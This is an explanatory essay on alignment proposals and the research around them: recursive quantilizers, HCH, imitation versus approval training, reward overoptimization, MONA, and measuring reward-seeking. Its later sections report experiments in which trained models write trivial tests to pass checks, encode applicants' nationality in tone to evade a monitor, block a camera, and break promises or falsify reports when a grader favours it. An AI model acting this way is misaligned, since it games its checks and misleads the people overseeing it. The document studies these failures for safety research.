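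The starting pair also resolves a conflict between two of his aims. A system that is free to reinterpret feedback might explain away anything it is told, but one that takes all feedback literally will repeat people's mistakes. The starting score applies all the feedback literally, which rules out some systems immediately. Scoring rules from later rounds can interpret the same feedback with more understanding. If people see a system do something stupid and add an example against it, that example affects the first selection.

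This all depends on people being able to recognise bad reasoning in a large neural network. Demski thinks they couldn't realistically give the necessary feedback without powerful tools for seeing how networks work. He also points out that a search has to run candidates to evaluate them, and a harmful candidate might do damage when it runs, even if the search is unlikely to select it.

### HCH and recursive quantilization part by part

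Both schemes define an ideal that nobody can build and a training process meant to approximate it. In both, people hand the hard philosophical questions to a system that is supposed to think them through. But the two schemes use their trees for different purposes.

| | HCH | Recursive quantilization |
|---|---|---|
| Output of one node | An answer to one question | A question-answering system |
| Who splits up a question | The person at each node | Nobody has to, although the chosen system may |
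| What the scheme selects | Nothing, unless the person compares options | A system, at random from the top fraction q |
| Where human judgement enters | At every node | In the starting pair and the feedback |
| What could cap ability | How well the person can split problems and combine replies | Which systems the base distributions contain, how small q can safely be, and which reasoning the scoring rules accept |

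In a comment under *Learning Normativity*, Demski compared his scheme with imitative amplification, the form of iterated amplification that trains a model to give the overseer's own answers. Such a model can learn to answer questions about values, about how to learn values, and so on, so it can also receive feedback at many levels. But it doesn't have to use that information to optimise anything, because people in HCH don't necessarily answer questions by search. Demski said this could be a safety advantage.

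In iterated amplification, a person also makes the final decision about how to use the system's abilities at every stage. Demski thinks this plausibly helps with alignment. It may also limit what the system can do, since everything depends on people planning well how to divide problems. Recursive quantilization removes the person from each node to avoid that limit. If people consider HCH the right way to reason, their feedback should lead the search towards systems that behave like HCH. If they find faults in it, the search should be able to find something better.

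Some people who heard about recursive quantilization asked Demski whether it could just be advice to the human in HCH. A person in the tree could ask how to judge a method of reasoning, ask for a better one, and then use the reply. Demski doesn't think this is equivalent. The person has to think of asking "How should I answer questions like this?", has to search well for a good reply, and can't keep asking about method forever without getting into a loop. Whatever the advice, people still carry out the reasoning, in steps that a person can understand and under whatever restrictions safety requires.

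Recursive quantilization can change the reasoner because it trains its systems on large amounts of data, as developers train other large models. A better method of reasoning may therefore take a form that no person could follow as a set of instructions. People still have to approve the method, either directly or through systems that learned from people how to judge. This may exclude some reasoning that uses information people can't check. Demski argues that if the judges still don't approve some reasoning after many rounds of improvement, no robustly aligned method could use it either.

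That argument assumes the ideal case, in which repeated rounds extend human judgement faithfully, so the final judges reject what people would reject on reflection. Most of Demski's objections to his own scheme are reasons to doubt this assumption.

### The bound after many rounds

A quantilizer limits risk in one round by limiting how hard it searches. Recursive quantilization searches again and again. Suppose each round's output becomes the base distribution for the next. After one round the risk is at most c/q, after two it is at most c/q², and after n rounds

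P(catastrophe) ≤ c/qⁿ

With c = 10⁻⁶ and q = 10⁻², the bound is one in 10,000 after one round and one in 100 after two. After three rounds it is 1, which rules out nothing. Repeated rounds make it possible to find very rare good systems, but also equally rare bad ones.

This is the worst case for a simplified process. In Demski's scheme the chosen systems propose new base distributions, which might be safer than the old ones. If every sound system proposes a distribution with the original c, each round adds at most one in 10,000 to the risk, and the total could reach 1% after 100 rounds. If c halves every round instead, the total never exceeds 2c/q, or one in 5,000, however many rounds there are. Demski had something similar in mind, with judges detecting catastrophes better as they improve, so that the risks sum to something negligible. He said it wasn't clear how to argue that the judges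 would improve by enough.

Random selection can also let errors spread through the tree. A quantilizer is meant to accept some mediocre choices in return for few catastrophic ones, but each search needs both a good enough scoring rule and a good enough base distribution to produce good outputs. A mediocre choice can be a poor scoring rule, which helps to select a poor system, which then supplies a poor base distribution to another search. If each of the 1,023 quantilizations in a ten-level tree had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one fault would be 64%. Faults needn't ruin the result if later systems can correct them, but Demski sees nothing in the structure itself that does so.

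He describes the hope as a basin of attraction in which each round produces systems that are better than the last and good enough to repair small errors. Outside the basin, errors compound. One commenter compared this to evolution, in which a single generation can change only a limited amount but many generations can end up almost anywhere.

Demski's most serious objection is that good systems may be rarer than catastrophic ones. To stay in the right basin, even the first search has to find a system that fits people's feedback closely, and hardly any candidates will. For each one that does, he expects many that fit badly but pursue other, catastrophic goals just as coherently. Suppose one candidate in a billion is good enough, and one in a million is coherent but has the wrong goals. Then q has to be about 10⁻⁹ while c is 10⁻⁶, so the bound c/q is 1,000, which is useless even in the first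 round.

Catastrophe can still be unlikely when the bound is useless, because a scoring rule that reliably ranked the wrong systems low would exclude them. But safety would then depend on the scoring rule's accuracy, and quantilizers are meant to avoid trusting the rule that much. The alternative is to start with a base distribution in which good systems are already common, and building that distribution is most of the difficulty.

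Demski also saw no guarantee that the scheme's picture of good reasoning would stay consistent from one round to the next, since the scheme rebuilds it from scratch each time. He was also concerned that each quantilizer returns a single system, so the scheme has no natural way to divide a problem among several experts who each understand part of it, as HCH is built to do.

### Staying close to a system that already works

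In comments on his own post, Demski suggested that the base distribution should contain small modifications of the current system instead of arbitrary neural networks. The search would then only have to improve a good system, rather than find one among a vast number of bad ones. For this to work, catastrophic modifications would have to be rare among the small ones.

"Nearby" is hard to define. A tiny change to a network's weights could reverse its scoring rule, so Demski prefers to compare systems by their answers. But even one changed answer can matter a great deal. For example, a system might keep almost the same scoring rule but now prefer successors that reverse it. Developers could also compare the answers of the system's successors, and of their successors, but each extra generation makes the distribution harder to sample from.

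Demski also proposed that every round should produce an improvement, and that the process should stop if it can't safely exclude its current and past systems from the next selection. The new system might have to do better on several measures at once, such as how well it answers test questions, how sound its reasoning looks, and how good its proposed scoring rules and base distributions are. He suggested requiring the chance of catastrophe to halve each round, though he hadn't worked out in detail how the risk would accumulate.

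As the sum above shows, halving would control the total if the estimates were right. But earlier systems make the estimates, and one that misjudges the risk can approve a dangerous successor, which then judges the next. Both repairs therefore rely on a starting system that is already competent and able to recognise catastrophic risks. Demski acknowledges that building such a system may require solving alignment, which would make the rest of the scheme unnecessary. He attributes this criticism, which also applies to iterated amplification, to MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky.

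### Can early feedback lock in a mistake?

People can't give all their feedback before training starts, because they need to see what the systems do. Demski expects them to alternate between adding feedback and running more rounds. If they run too many rounds too early, a half-trained system may become certain that people are wrong about something important and stop using their feedback. It is hard to know in advance how many rounds are too many.

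Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the proposal for a newsletter, argued in the comments that if the first pieces of feedback determine how the system interprets everything later, they have to be right. Otherwise they might lock in a policy of ignoring all further feedback. Demski replied that developers would ideally restart training after every new piece of feedback, so that all of it was present from the beginning. He conceded that this was impractical and said real systems should approximate it.

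Shah then argued that if the order of feedback matters, bad early feedback can cause a bad outcome, and if it doesn't, the system can't consistently improve its interpretation of feedback over time. Demski thought that restarting avoids both problems. The starting score, based on a literal interpretation of all the feedback, selects the first systems. Those systems interpret the same feedback again with slightly more understanding and help select the next ones. The interpretation improves each round without depending on the order in which the feedback arrived.

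Shah still thought the feedback that shaped the first systems could lock in a bad interpretation. The two agreed to leave it there, and Shah suggested that writing the new procedure in pseudocode would settle the matter. Restarting seems to remove the dependence on order, but the result still depends on the starting pair. If a literal reading of all the feedback selects systems that misinterpret it, the next round inherits their misinterpretation, and restarting with the same data and the same pair would probably produce the same result. People would have to notice the mistake and add feedback that works even when read literally.

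They also disagreed about how much the scheme needed to achieve. Demski wanted a method that would keep working for systems of any ability. Shah had come to doubt that such a method exists, and preferred one that people could repair when it stopped working. Shah's example was a system that acts freely only in situations on an approved list, which people extend over time, and otherwise falls back on a safe policy.

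Demski doesn't appear to have developed recursive quantilization any further. When he wrote *Recursive Quantilizers II*, he had already begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point. The later posts in his sequence *Pointing at Normativity*, including *Meaning & Agency* and *Complete Feedback*, take up other subjects.

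## Is copying HCH safer than maximising its approval?

Iterated amplification can train its model in two ways. Imitative amplification trains it to give the answer that the overseer, a person consulting the current model, would give. Approval-based amplification trains it to give the answer the overseer would rate highest. Hubinger argued in 2020 that imitation is safer because we know what a perfect imitator would be. William Saunders had argued in 2019 that the two methods produce much the same result.

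### Judging an objective by its best case

A loss function gives a model a penalty during training, and training tries to make the penalty small. Hubinger calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model with the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what we want. Writing L(M) for the loss of a model M, the condition is:

for every M with L(M) = min L, M is trying to do what we want

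The word "trying" leaves room for honest mistakes, which HCH would certainly make.

Hubinger considers the models that would reach the lowest possible loss, though no real model does, because of Goodhart's law. As stronger models reach lower losses, the link between loss and the intended goal becomes more likely to fail. If the models with the lowest possible loss are known to be good, the link holds at that extreme. It can still fail at higher losses, so Hubinger doesn't treat this condition as a guarantee of safety.

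Under imitative amplification, a model reaches the lowest loss by answering every question as a person consulting that same model would, which is the definition of HCH. This assumes unlimited data and training, and chains of sub-questions that end. Whether the objective is outer aligned at optimum therefore depends on whether HCH is aligned. Hubinger thinks HCH probably is, because designers can tell the people in it not to do anything reckless, such as running arbitrary computer programs.

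One commenter replied that human society also consists of people, and often does things that no intelligent person would decide to do. Another pointed out that HCH is trivially aligned if its members refuse to answer anything but simple arithmetic, so the claim needs to specify some level of ability. Hubinger accepted this and restated the claim to say that an HCH made of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be too weak than to be unaligned.

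Approval-based amplification has a different optimum. In Hubinger's analysis, the newest model gives the answer that a person advised by an older model would approve of most. That older model gave the answer that a person advised by a still older model would approve of most, and so on. The result is Christiano's max-HCHᴬ, a tree of people interspersed with models that maximise approval. Showing that this tree is safe would require predicting how a great many powerful maximisers behave when each faces a different judge.

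Suppose the overseer has the same weakness as the flawed judge from the beginning and gives the same mix of answers as before (0.1% misleading, 1% excellent, the rest mediocre). A perfect imitator would mislead 0.1% of the time, while a perfect approval-seeker would mislead every time, because this overseer gives misleading answers the most approval.

Approval might be made to behave like imitation if the overseer wrote an answer first, then read the model's answer and rated how close the two were. Hubinger doubts that this escapes the problem, since the person still reads the model's answer, and reading it may change how they think about the rating. He concedes that HCH would be the optimum if the rating really measured distance from what the person would have done before seeing the model's answer. However, a person who has just read a persuasive text can't be relied on to judge that distance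 accurately.

### Can any loss function pass?

A commenter called Ofer objected that no loss function that depends only on outputs can meet Hubinger's condition. For any model with the lowest possible loss, there could be a second model that gives the same answers but begins each run by hacking the operating system. The second model would have the same loss, even though it is plainly not trying to do what we want.

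Hubinger replied that he would count every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output, which gives the hacking model different outputs. But a loss that compares only text is still the same for both models, so the reply works only if training also scores what the model does to its computer, or if something else rules out such behaviour. *Prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, a later post on the definition, favours leaving these side channels out of it. In the comments there, Rohin Shah explained that if they are left in, the model with the lowest loss would take over the world and then feed itself questions it could already answer.

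Shah also disliked the definition because "optimal" means little unless the questions are specified. A model that has memorised the training answers has perfect loss on the training data but could do anything on other questions. Hubinger's version requires the lowest loss on every question the model is ever given. The post argues that a perfect predictor in this sense could not manipulate anybody, because changing an answer to influence someone would make it wrong.

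The exception is a prediction that influences what it predicts. This happens in imitative amplification, where the model predicts a person who is consulting the model. If the model optimised its total loss over many questions, it might give that person simpler and less useful advice because, as Hubinger notes, this would make the person easier to predict. He wants models that optimise only for matching the overseer on the current question.

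Alex Turner rejects the whole framing. CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard* (2023) summarises his essay, which describes the usual strategy as capturing what people want in a loss function, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care about nothing else. He argues that each step adds an unnecessary assumption or a serious and unnecessary difficulty. His complaint applies most strongly to approval, because a system that cares only about its grade has an incentive to look for the grader's mistakes.

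Ofer's and Shah's objections apply to both imitation and approval. Because of them, "outer aligned at optimum" is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, but Hubinger's comparison still holds. On the ordinary output channel, the optimum for imitation is a tree of people, whereas nobody knows how to describe the optimum for approval.

### Two updates that lead to the same answer

Saunders, writing as William_S (2019), countered in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* that, with unlimited computation, imitation and reinforcement learning let amplification perform the same tasks in much the same way.

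Let M1 be the current model, and let M2 be the amplified version, built from many copies of M1. Y is a question and D is the set of possible answers. Write S(X) for M2's reply to "How good is answer X to Y?", and p(X) for the probability that the model in training gives answer X. Saunders compared two ways to update the model:

```
BEST-ANSWER UPDATE (which Saunders calls imitation)
    X* = M1's answer to Y
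    repeat n times:
        X = an answer sampled from D
        if S(X) > S(X*):  X* = X
    adjust the model along  ∇ p(X*)

REINFORCE UPDATE (reinforcement learning)
    X = an answer sampled from M1
    adjust the model along  S(X) · ∇ log p(X)
```

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction of the step that most quickly increases the quantity written after it. REINFORCE is a standard method for learning from a score that can only be found by trying an answer.

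The best-answer update is best-of-n sampling with M2 as the judge. If D is finite, sampling can produce every answer in it, and n is large, then X* is almost certainly the answer M2 scores highest. Training then raises that answer's probability towards 1.

For REINFORCE, consider the average step over all the answers the model might sample. Since ∇ log p(X) equals ∇p(X)/p(X), the probabilities cancel:

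Σ p(X) · S(X) · ∇ log p(X) = Σ S(X) · ∇p(X) = ∇ Σ p(X) · S(X)

The last sum is the model's average score, so each step, on average, moves the model towards a higher average score. That score reaches its maximum only when the model always gives a top-scoring answer. With perfect learning and unlimited computation, both updates therefore end at the answer X that maximises S(X).

Suppose M2 gives misleading answers a score of 10, excellent ones 8 and mediocre ones 5, and the model starts with the frequencies in the example above. The model's average score is then 5.035. If training can adjust each answer's probability freely, REINFORCE favours answers that score above the current average, so excellent and misleading answers both become more common at first. Once the average passes 8, excellent answers start to become less common, and in the end only misleading ones are left. The best-answer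 update reaches the same result as soon as it happens to sample a misleading answer.

### Is the best-answer update imitation?

Wei Dai, commenting on the post, couldn't see why an imitating model should search for the highest-scoring answer. If M2 searches only a little before it answers, for safety, a model that imitates M2 should give the answer M2 gives after that small search, even if a longer search would have found a higher-scoring one.

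Shah agreed. Replacing M2's rating with any other reward turns the best-answer update into an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that combines random search with gradient steps. To imitate M2, Shah said, developers should ask it many questions, record its answers, and train the model on the pairs. In the running example, a model trained this way would settle at 0.1% misleading answers, however long training went on.

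Saunders replied that he meant an overseer who could do anything, including setting up a search over all possible answers and returning the best one. Designers could forbid such a search, but he thought it might be hard to do that while keeping the system capable, and nobody had worked out what a safe, limited search would look like.

Dai and Shah are right about the algorithm, because the best-answer update maximises approval even when the overseer would never have done so, and an imitator does not. Saunders is right on the narrower point that imitation does not itself limit search. If the overseer maximises, a faithful copy will too. Both methods can therefore produce maximising behaviour, but only approval training does so by default.

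Hubinger's argument therefore depends on the overseer showing restraint, as Saunders argued in reply. Instructions not to run arbitrary programs, or search all possible texts for the one that wins most approval, are what would set imitative amplification apart, and somebody still has to write them. Restrictions can also make maximising approval safer. For example, an automatic check could discard any answer outside a defined safe class, or a sceptical judge could reject whatever they don't understand.

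Dai also worried that a long REINFORCE run would eventually find and reward an answer that exploits a weakness in M2, and he wondered whether to quantilize instead of maximising. Saunders thought the problem affected both of his updates and suggested two possible solutions. M2 might put more effort into checking each new answer as the number of samples grows, so that it never accepts a bad one, or it might reject many probably good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He acknowledged that both ideas still had to be worked out.

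### When the overseer outgrows the learner

If imitation has the better optimum, it is surprising that Christiano and Ought moved away from it. They don't seem to have thought that perfect imitation would be too weak. Hubinger's *Weak HCH accesses EXP* later proved that imitative and approval-based amplification can both, in the ideal case, solve every problem in EXP, the class of yes-or-no questions a computer can settle in time exponential in the question's length. The proof assumes that people follow a suitable strategy without error and that the models reach the optimum. It establishes the same minimum power for both methods, so it gives no reason to prefer either for what it could ideally solve.

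But real models don't imitate perfectly. Amplification is meant to make the overseer much stronger than the model, and at some point the overseer does things that the model can't copy. In a comment on ESRogs's post *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Christiano wrote that copying exactly what an expert does is generally much harder than doing the expert's task, and that in amplification "you are never going to have enough capacity to exactly imitate." An approximate copy may lose what was good about the original. For example, a robot that roughly copies how someone's arm moves towards a glass may well fail to pick up the glass.

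Christiano's Arbital post *Against mimicry* gives a sharper example. A person teaching a robot to stack blocks succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and drops the pile the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can drop them just as the person does. Which behaviour would best imitate the person?

Let f be the share of trials in which the robot drops the blocks. The person never stacks slowly, so the two behave alike only when both fail, which has probability 0.05 × f. This is highest when f = 1, so the robot best matches the person by always dropping the blocks, even though the person nearly always succeeds. Training the robot to predict the person's behaviour gives the same result, because the robot cannot reduce its loss on the quick successes but can reduce its loss on the failures by failing more often. Training it on someone's ratings of the results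 would have taught it to stack the blocks slowly.

This is a serious problem for Hubinger's argument, because the optimum here is good. A robot that matched the person exactly would stack the blocks 95% of the time. But for a robot that can't do this, lowering the loss makes the outcome worse, so a good optimum helps only with models that can come close to it.

Christiano had two other reasons. First, a language model writes its answer piece by piece, so an imitator has to know what the overseer would write next after every possible beginning, which may be harder than producing one good answer. Second, he thought researchers would need to solve "informed oversight" anyway, meaning they would have to give an overseer enough insight into how a model produced an answer to judge it properly. Solving that would provide a reliable reward, so he saw nothing to gain from avoiding reinforcement learning.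 Geoffrey Irving, who worked on the debate proposal, said that neither he nor Christiano was happy to rely very heavily on amplification being purely supervised learning.

Dai later summarised an email exchange about this with Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger, in which he had suggested another solution. Teachers don't show a child everything they can do, and he suggested that researchers could study how an overseer might likewise "dumb itself down". Perhaps it could do this by trial and error, raising the difficulty until the model stops learning well, then going back a little and trying a different way to improve. He didn't get a reply on this point.

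### Meeting halfway

Christiano had proposed something similar in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital. The demonstrator performs the task in a way the learner can copy. The proposal has three players: Hugh, the human; Arthur, the AI system in training; and Eva, another AI system, which acts as a detective.

1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva looks at the two results and guesses which is Hugh's.
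3. Arthur learns to make Eva mistake him for Hugh.
4. Hugh must always complete the task, but within that limit he tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur.

In the block example, Eva soon notices that only Hugh stacks quickly, so Hugh slows down to ten seconds. He also stops dropping the blocks, because he has to complete the task every time. Dropping them would now give Arthur away, so Arthur can pass as Hugh only by stacking the blocks slowly, as everyone wanted.

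Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. Eva adopts the rule that whoever collects a star is human. An AI trained to satisfy that rule may chase stars and score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score in other ways. The human can fix this by looking at Eva's rule and then playing as well as possible without collecting stars. Christiano thinks researchers already do this informally when they choose demonstrations that their systems can follow.

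The method can teach Arthur only what lies in the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, for example, they have no way of moving in common. Training fails if Eva can divide the ways of doing the task into two sets, one containing nothing Hugh can learn and the other nothing Arthur can learn. Rounds of amplification would then have to build on the abilities they share, and Christiano was unsure how often that would work.

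The scheme is attractive because Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh, never for the results of his actions, so any effort to bring about an outcome comes from Hugh. It also partly answers Hubinger's objection to rating by closeness. When a human checks one of Arthur's decisions, Hugh chooses an action without seeing Arthur's, so a persuasive answer from Arthur can't sway Hugh's choice. Eva then compares the two actions.

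Meeting halfway still relies on a judge, Eva, and narrows the capacity gap by requiring more of her. She has to be able to tell success from failure, and Christiano notes that experiments with this kind of game work only if Eva and Arthur stay roughly evenly matched. If Arthur becomes more capable than Eva, he may find ways to look like Hugh to her without being like Hugh. Hugh also has to understand Eva's rules well enough to work around them, which gets harder as the rules become more complicated.

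### Imitation where it works, approval where it must

After this exchange, Saunders settled on a compromise. For problems that people can solve by splitting them up, without search, he thought imitation was more likely to be safe by default than approval. He wanted to use imitation as much as possible, "falling back to approval only if needed". But he worried about how many problems might need an approval-maximising search anyway, since putting one inside an imitated tree brings back the dangers of maximising approval. One such problem is finding better ways to split questions than people already use. He didn't know how imitation could do that without searching for the method that gets the most approval.

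His 2019 post shows how one system could combine imitation with approval maximisation, using the example of a program playing a video game. The system learns to answer "What is a good action to take here?" by seeking a high rating. The rating comes from a second question, "How good is this action?", which the system answers by imitating a careful reasoner. That reasoner in turn asks "What is the most useful thing to know about the consequences of this action?", and the system again learns to answer by seeking a high rating. Reinforcement learning can then improve the ratings as well as the choice of actions, because the reasoner can rate an action better when it has better information. It also means that the imitated reasoner relies on information from a model trained to get high ratings.

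## How much harm does optimising for a judge do in practice?

Saunders wanted to use approval only where imitation fails. The cost of that fallback depends on how soon a model trained for high ratings starts to exploit its judge. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings were too expensive to collect for every answer, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from its judgements. The researchers optimised a language model against the proxies and watched the gold score, which rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. They also fitted curves to the gold score, using d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. (KL divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.)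 The curves were

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

with constants α and β that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = α/2β. Larger proxies did better, so a better judge postpones the harm.

### Penalties for drift

Developers who train a model on a reward usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty worked much like stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved, but the gold score at any given distance was no better than without the penalty.

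The running example shows why. Write P₀(X) for the original chance of answer X, S(X) for its score and λ for the strength of the penalty. The model that maximises its average score minus λ times the KL divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to

P₀(X) · e^(S(X)/λ)

With the earlier scores of 10 for misleading answers, 8 for excellent ones and 5 for mediocre ones, the result is as follows.

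| Penalty strength λ | Misleading | Excellent | Mediocre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 4.3% | 94.5% |
| 1 | 11% | 15% | 74% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 24% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 15% | 4% |

Excellent answers never exceed about 24%, because the penalty applies equally to good and bad departures. It also limits only the average drift, whereas a quantilizer limits how much more likely any single answer can become. At λ = 0.5, misleading answers are about 800 times as common as they were before optimisation.

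Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a harsher result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). If a judge occasionally overrates an answer by an enormous amount, a model can earn an arbitrarily high score while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful. The reward models they examined didn't seem to make errors of this kind. Huang and colleagues designed an alternative to best-of-n for selecting answers at run time, which penalises drift from the original model more strictly than KL does. They proved that its answers don't get worse as the number of samples grows.

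### Rewarding one step at a time

Another approach is to limit how far ahead the agent optimises. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways of exploiting a reward. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two actions together. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then hand in work that passes it.

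Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. At step i, it looks for the action that maximises

rᵢ + expected later rewards

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the second term with the overseer's own forecast:

rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The overseer's approval is an estimate of how much an action will help later, made without seeing its results. An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. It gains nothing from setting up a trick that would only work later, but it can gain from persuading the overseer that a bad step is a good one.

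Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second language model scored the tests for correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write tests that were correct but trivial, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was higher than that of the MONA model, but it did worse on a hidden set of good tests. (The prompt told both models to act as bad programmers, since otherwise they would have started out too good for training to improve them much.)

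In the second environment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers had built the data so that the correct decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that almost never triggered the monitor, yet scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its rewrites. When the researchers took a Welsh teacher's application and changed only the nationality to English, the rewrite stopped describing her debts as low and began to stress how little disposable income she had. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationality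 made no difference to its decisions.

A mistake in one run suggests that the monitor did not cause the model to hide its reasoning. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid it. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid the subject before training.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushes a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game once it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. If it first blocks the camera with one box, it can score with both. This trick raises its score unless doing so takes at least 100 extra moves. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned the trick, but the MONA agent didn't.

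Here the researchers also varied the quality of the overseer's foresight by adding random errors. When that foresight was poor, a fully short-sighted agent did the intended task less reliably. A somewhat longer planning horizon restored good performance, and even with large errors there was a horizon at which the agent did the task without blocking the camera. But someone has to find that horizon, and with a longer one the agent blocks the camera again.

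### What MONA gives up

MONA's protection fails if the approval depends on results. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with a simulation in which a fixed copy of the model read the summary and made the decision, and the outcome was used as the approval. The model in training soon learned to signal the nationality to the fixed copy through the tone of the summary.

Single-step hacks also remain possible. In the programming task, a model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to catch, and advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate. MONA makes no difference to a misleading answer to a single question, because the whole exploit fits into one step.

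The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. AlphaGo's Move 37, for example, would be difficult or impossible to learn this way. None of the three environments contains a brilliant plan that the overseer would fail to appreciate, so the experiments don't measure how much performance would be lost. The researchers advised against training the systems of the time with MONA and recommended better monitoring first.

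MONA is a form of approval training, and Farquhar and colleagues trace it to Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. The MONA results offer some support for Saunders's view that restrictions can make maximising approval safer. They are weaker evidence about Hubinger's comparison, because neither of the methods tested was imitation.

### Supervising steps and supervising outcomes

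In process supervision, an overseer rewards each step, while in outcome supervision the overseer rewards only the result. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues compared the two on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Both methods produced similar rates of wrong final answers, but outcome supervision alone left more solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. To get correct reasoning as well, the researchers needed either feedback on the steps or a reward model that had learned to imitate such feedback.

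Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues made the comparison at run time in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They searched heavily, sampling 1,860 solutions to each competition problem and using a reward model to pick one. A reward model trained on human labels for every step picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers. A smaller comparison with matched training data also favoured the model trained on step labels.

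However, supervising each step during training is not enough to prevent the tricks. In the MONA experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning received the same step-by-step rewards as MONA and still learned them. The two methods differed only in whether later rewards could reinforce earlier steps. Process supervision improves the judge, while MONA removes one incentive to fool it, and a developer could use either without the other.

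### Learning what the grader wants

A model can exploit a reward without any representation of it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat in a racing game that kept circling to hit targets worth points instead of finishing the race. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, calls this reward-hacking without reward-seeking. A reward-seeker works out what would earn a high reward and does it. It may still behave well, for example by deciding not to fake a test result because a grader would probably notice.

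Good behaviour of this sort is hard to tell apart from the real thing, since both earn the same reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, according to which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy read documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how a model behaved. If G is the grader, D the other party and f the style, the measure is

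R(G wants f, D doesn't) − R(D wants f, G doesn't)

where R is how often the model uses the style. A model that cares only about users should get a negative number, and one that follows the grader a positive number.

An earlier version with only one party per document failed because a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership, on reading that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership would want it too. The new version removes that ambiguity by setting two parties against each other. The researchers checked it on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it mostly identified the right one. However, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four tests. The researchers attribute this to weak training, and the model did at least lean more towards users than the original model had.

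They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. This increase was clear in two of the four main tests and uncertain in the other two. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader, for instance users against EU law, so the later checkpoints hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever they read.

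The most worrying result concerns honesty. A model had to promise its supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise if the grader wants the task done | Breaks its promise if the grader wants honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as having the opposite preference. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read any documents, so the documents about a grader that values honesty changed its behaviour more. A second test, in which the model could complete its task by falsifying reports to a regulator, showed a similar pattern.

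The 9% figure is not very reassuring, because it means that the late checkpoint usually kept its word when it believed the grader wanted that. This gives no reason to expect honesty when there is no grader or the grader is careless. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. In gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose after that training from 33 to 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

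### Why a habit of pleasing graders could spread

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple account of how training changes the frequency of a behaviour. Beam's developers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest. In each batch, a behaviour gains weight (on a logarithmic scale) of

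Δθ = κη · π · A

Here π is the share of answers that show the behaviour, A is their average advantage over the group in standard deviations, and κη is a constant of the training method.

Suppose there are only two behaviours, and one earns g standard deviations more than the other. The group average lies between them, so the better-paid behaviour has an advantage of g(1 − π) and the other has −gπ. The logarithm of the odds between them then grows in each batch by

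κη · πg(1 − π) + κη · (1 − π)gπ = 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

Rare behaviours therefore spread very slowly at first. If g stays constant, a behaviour that starts in 0.1% of answers needs about nine times as many batches to reach half of all answers as one that starts in 1%. A behaviour that never appears gets no reward, so it doesn't spread.

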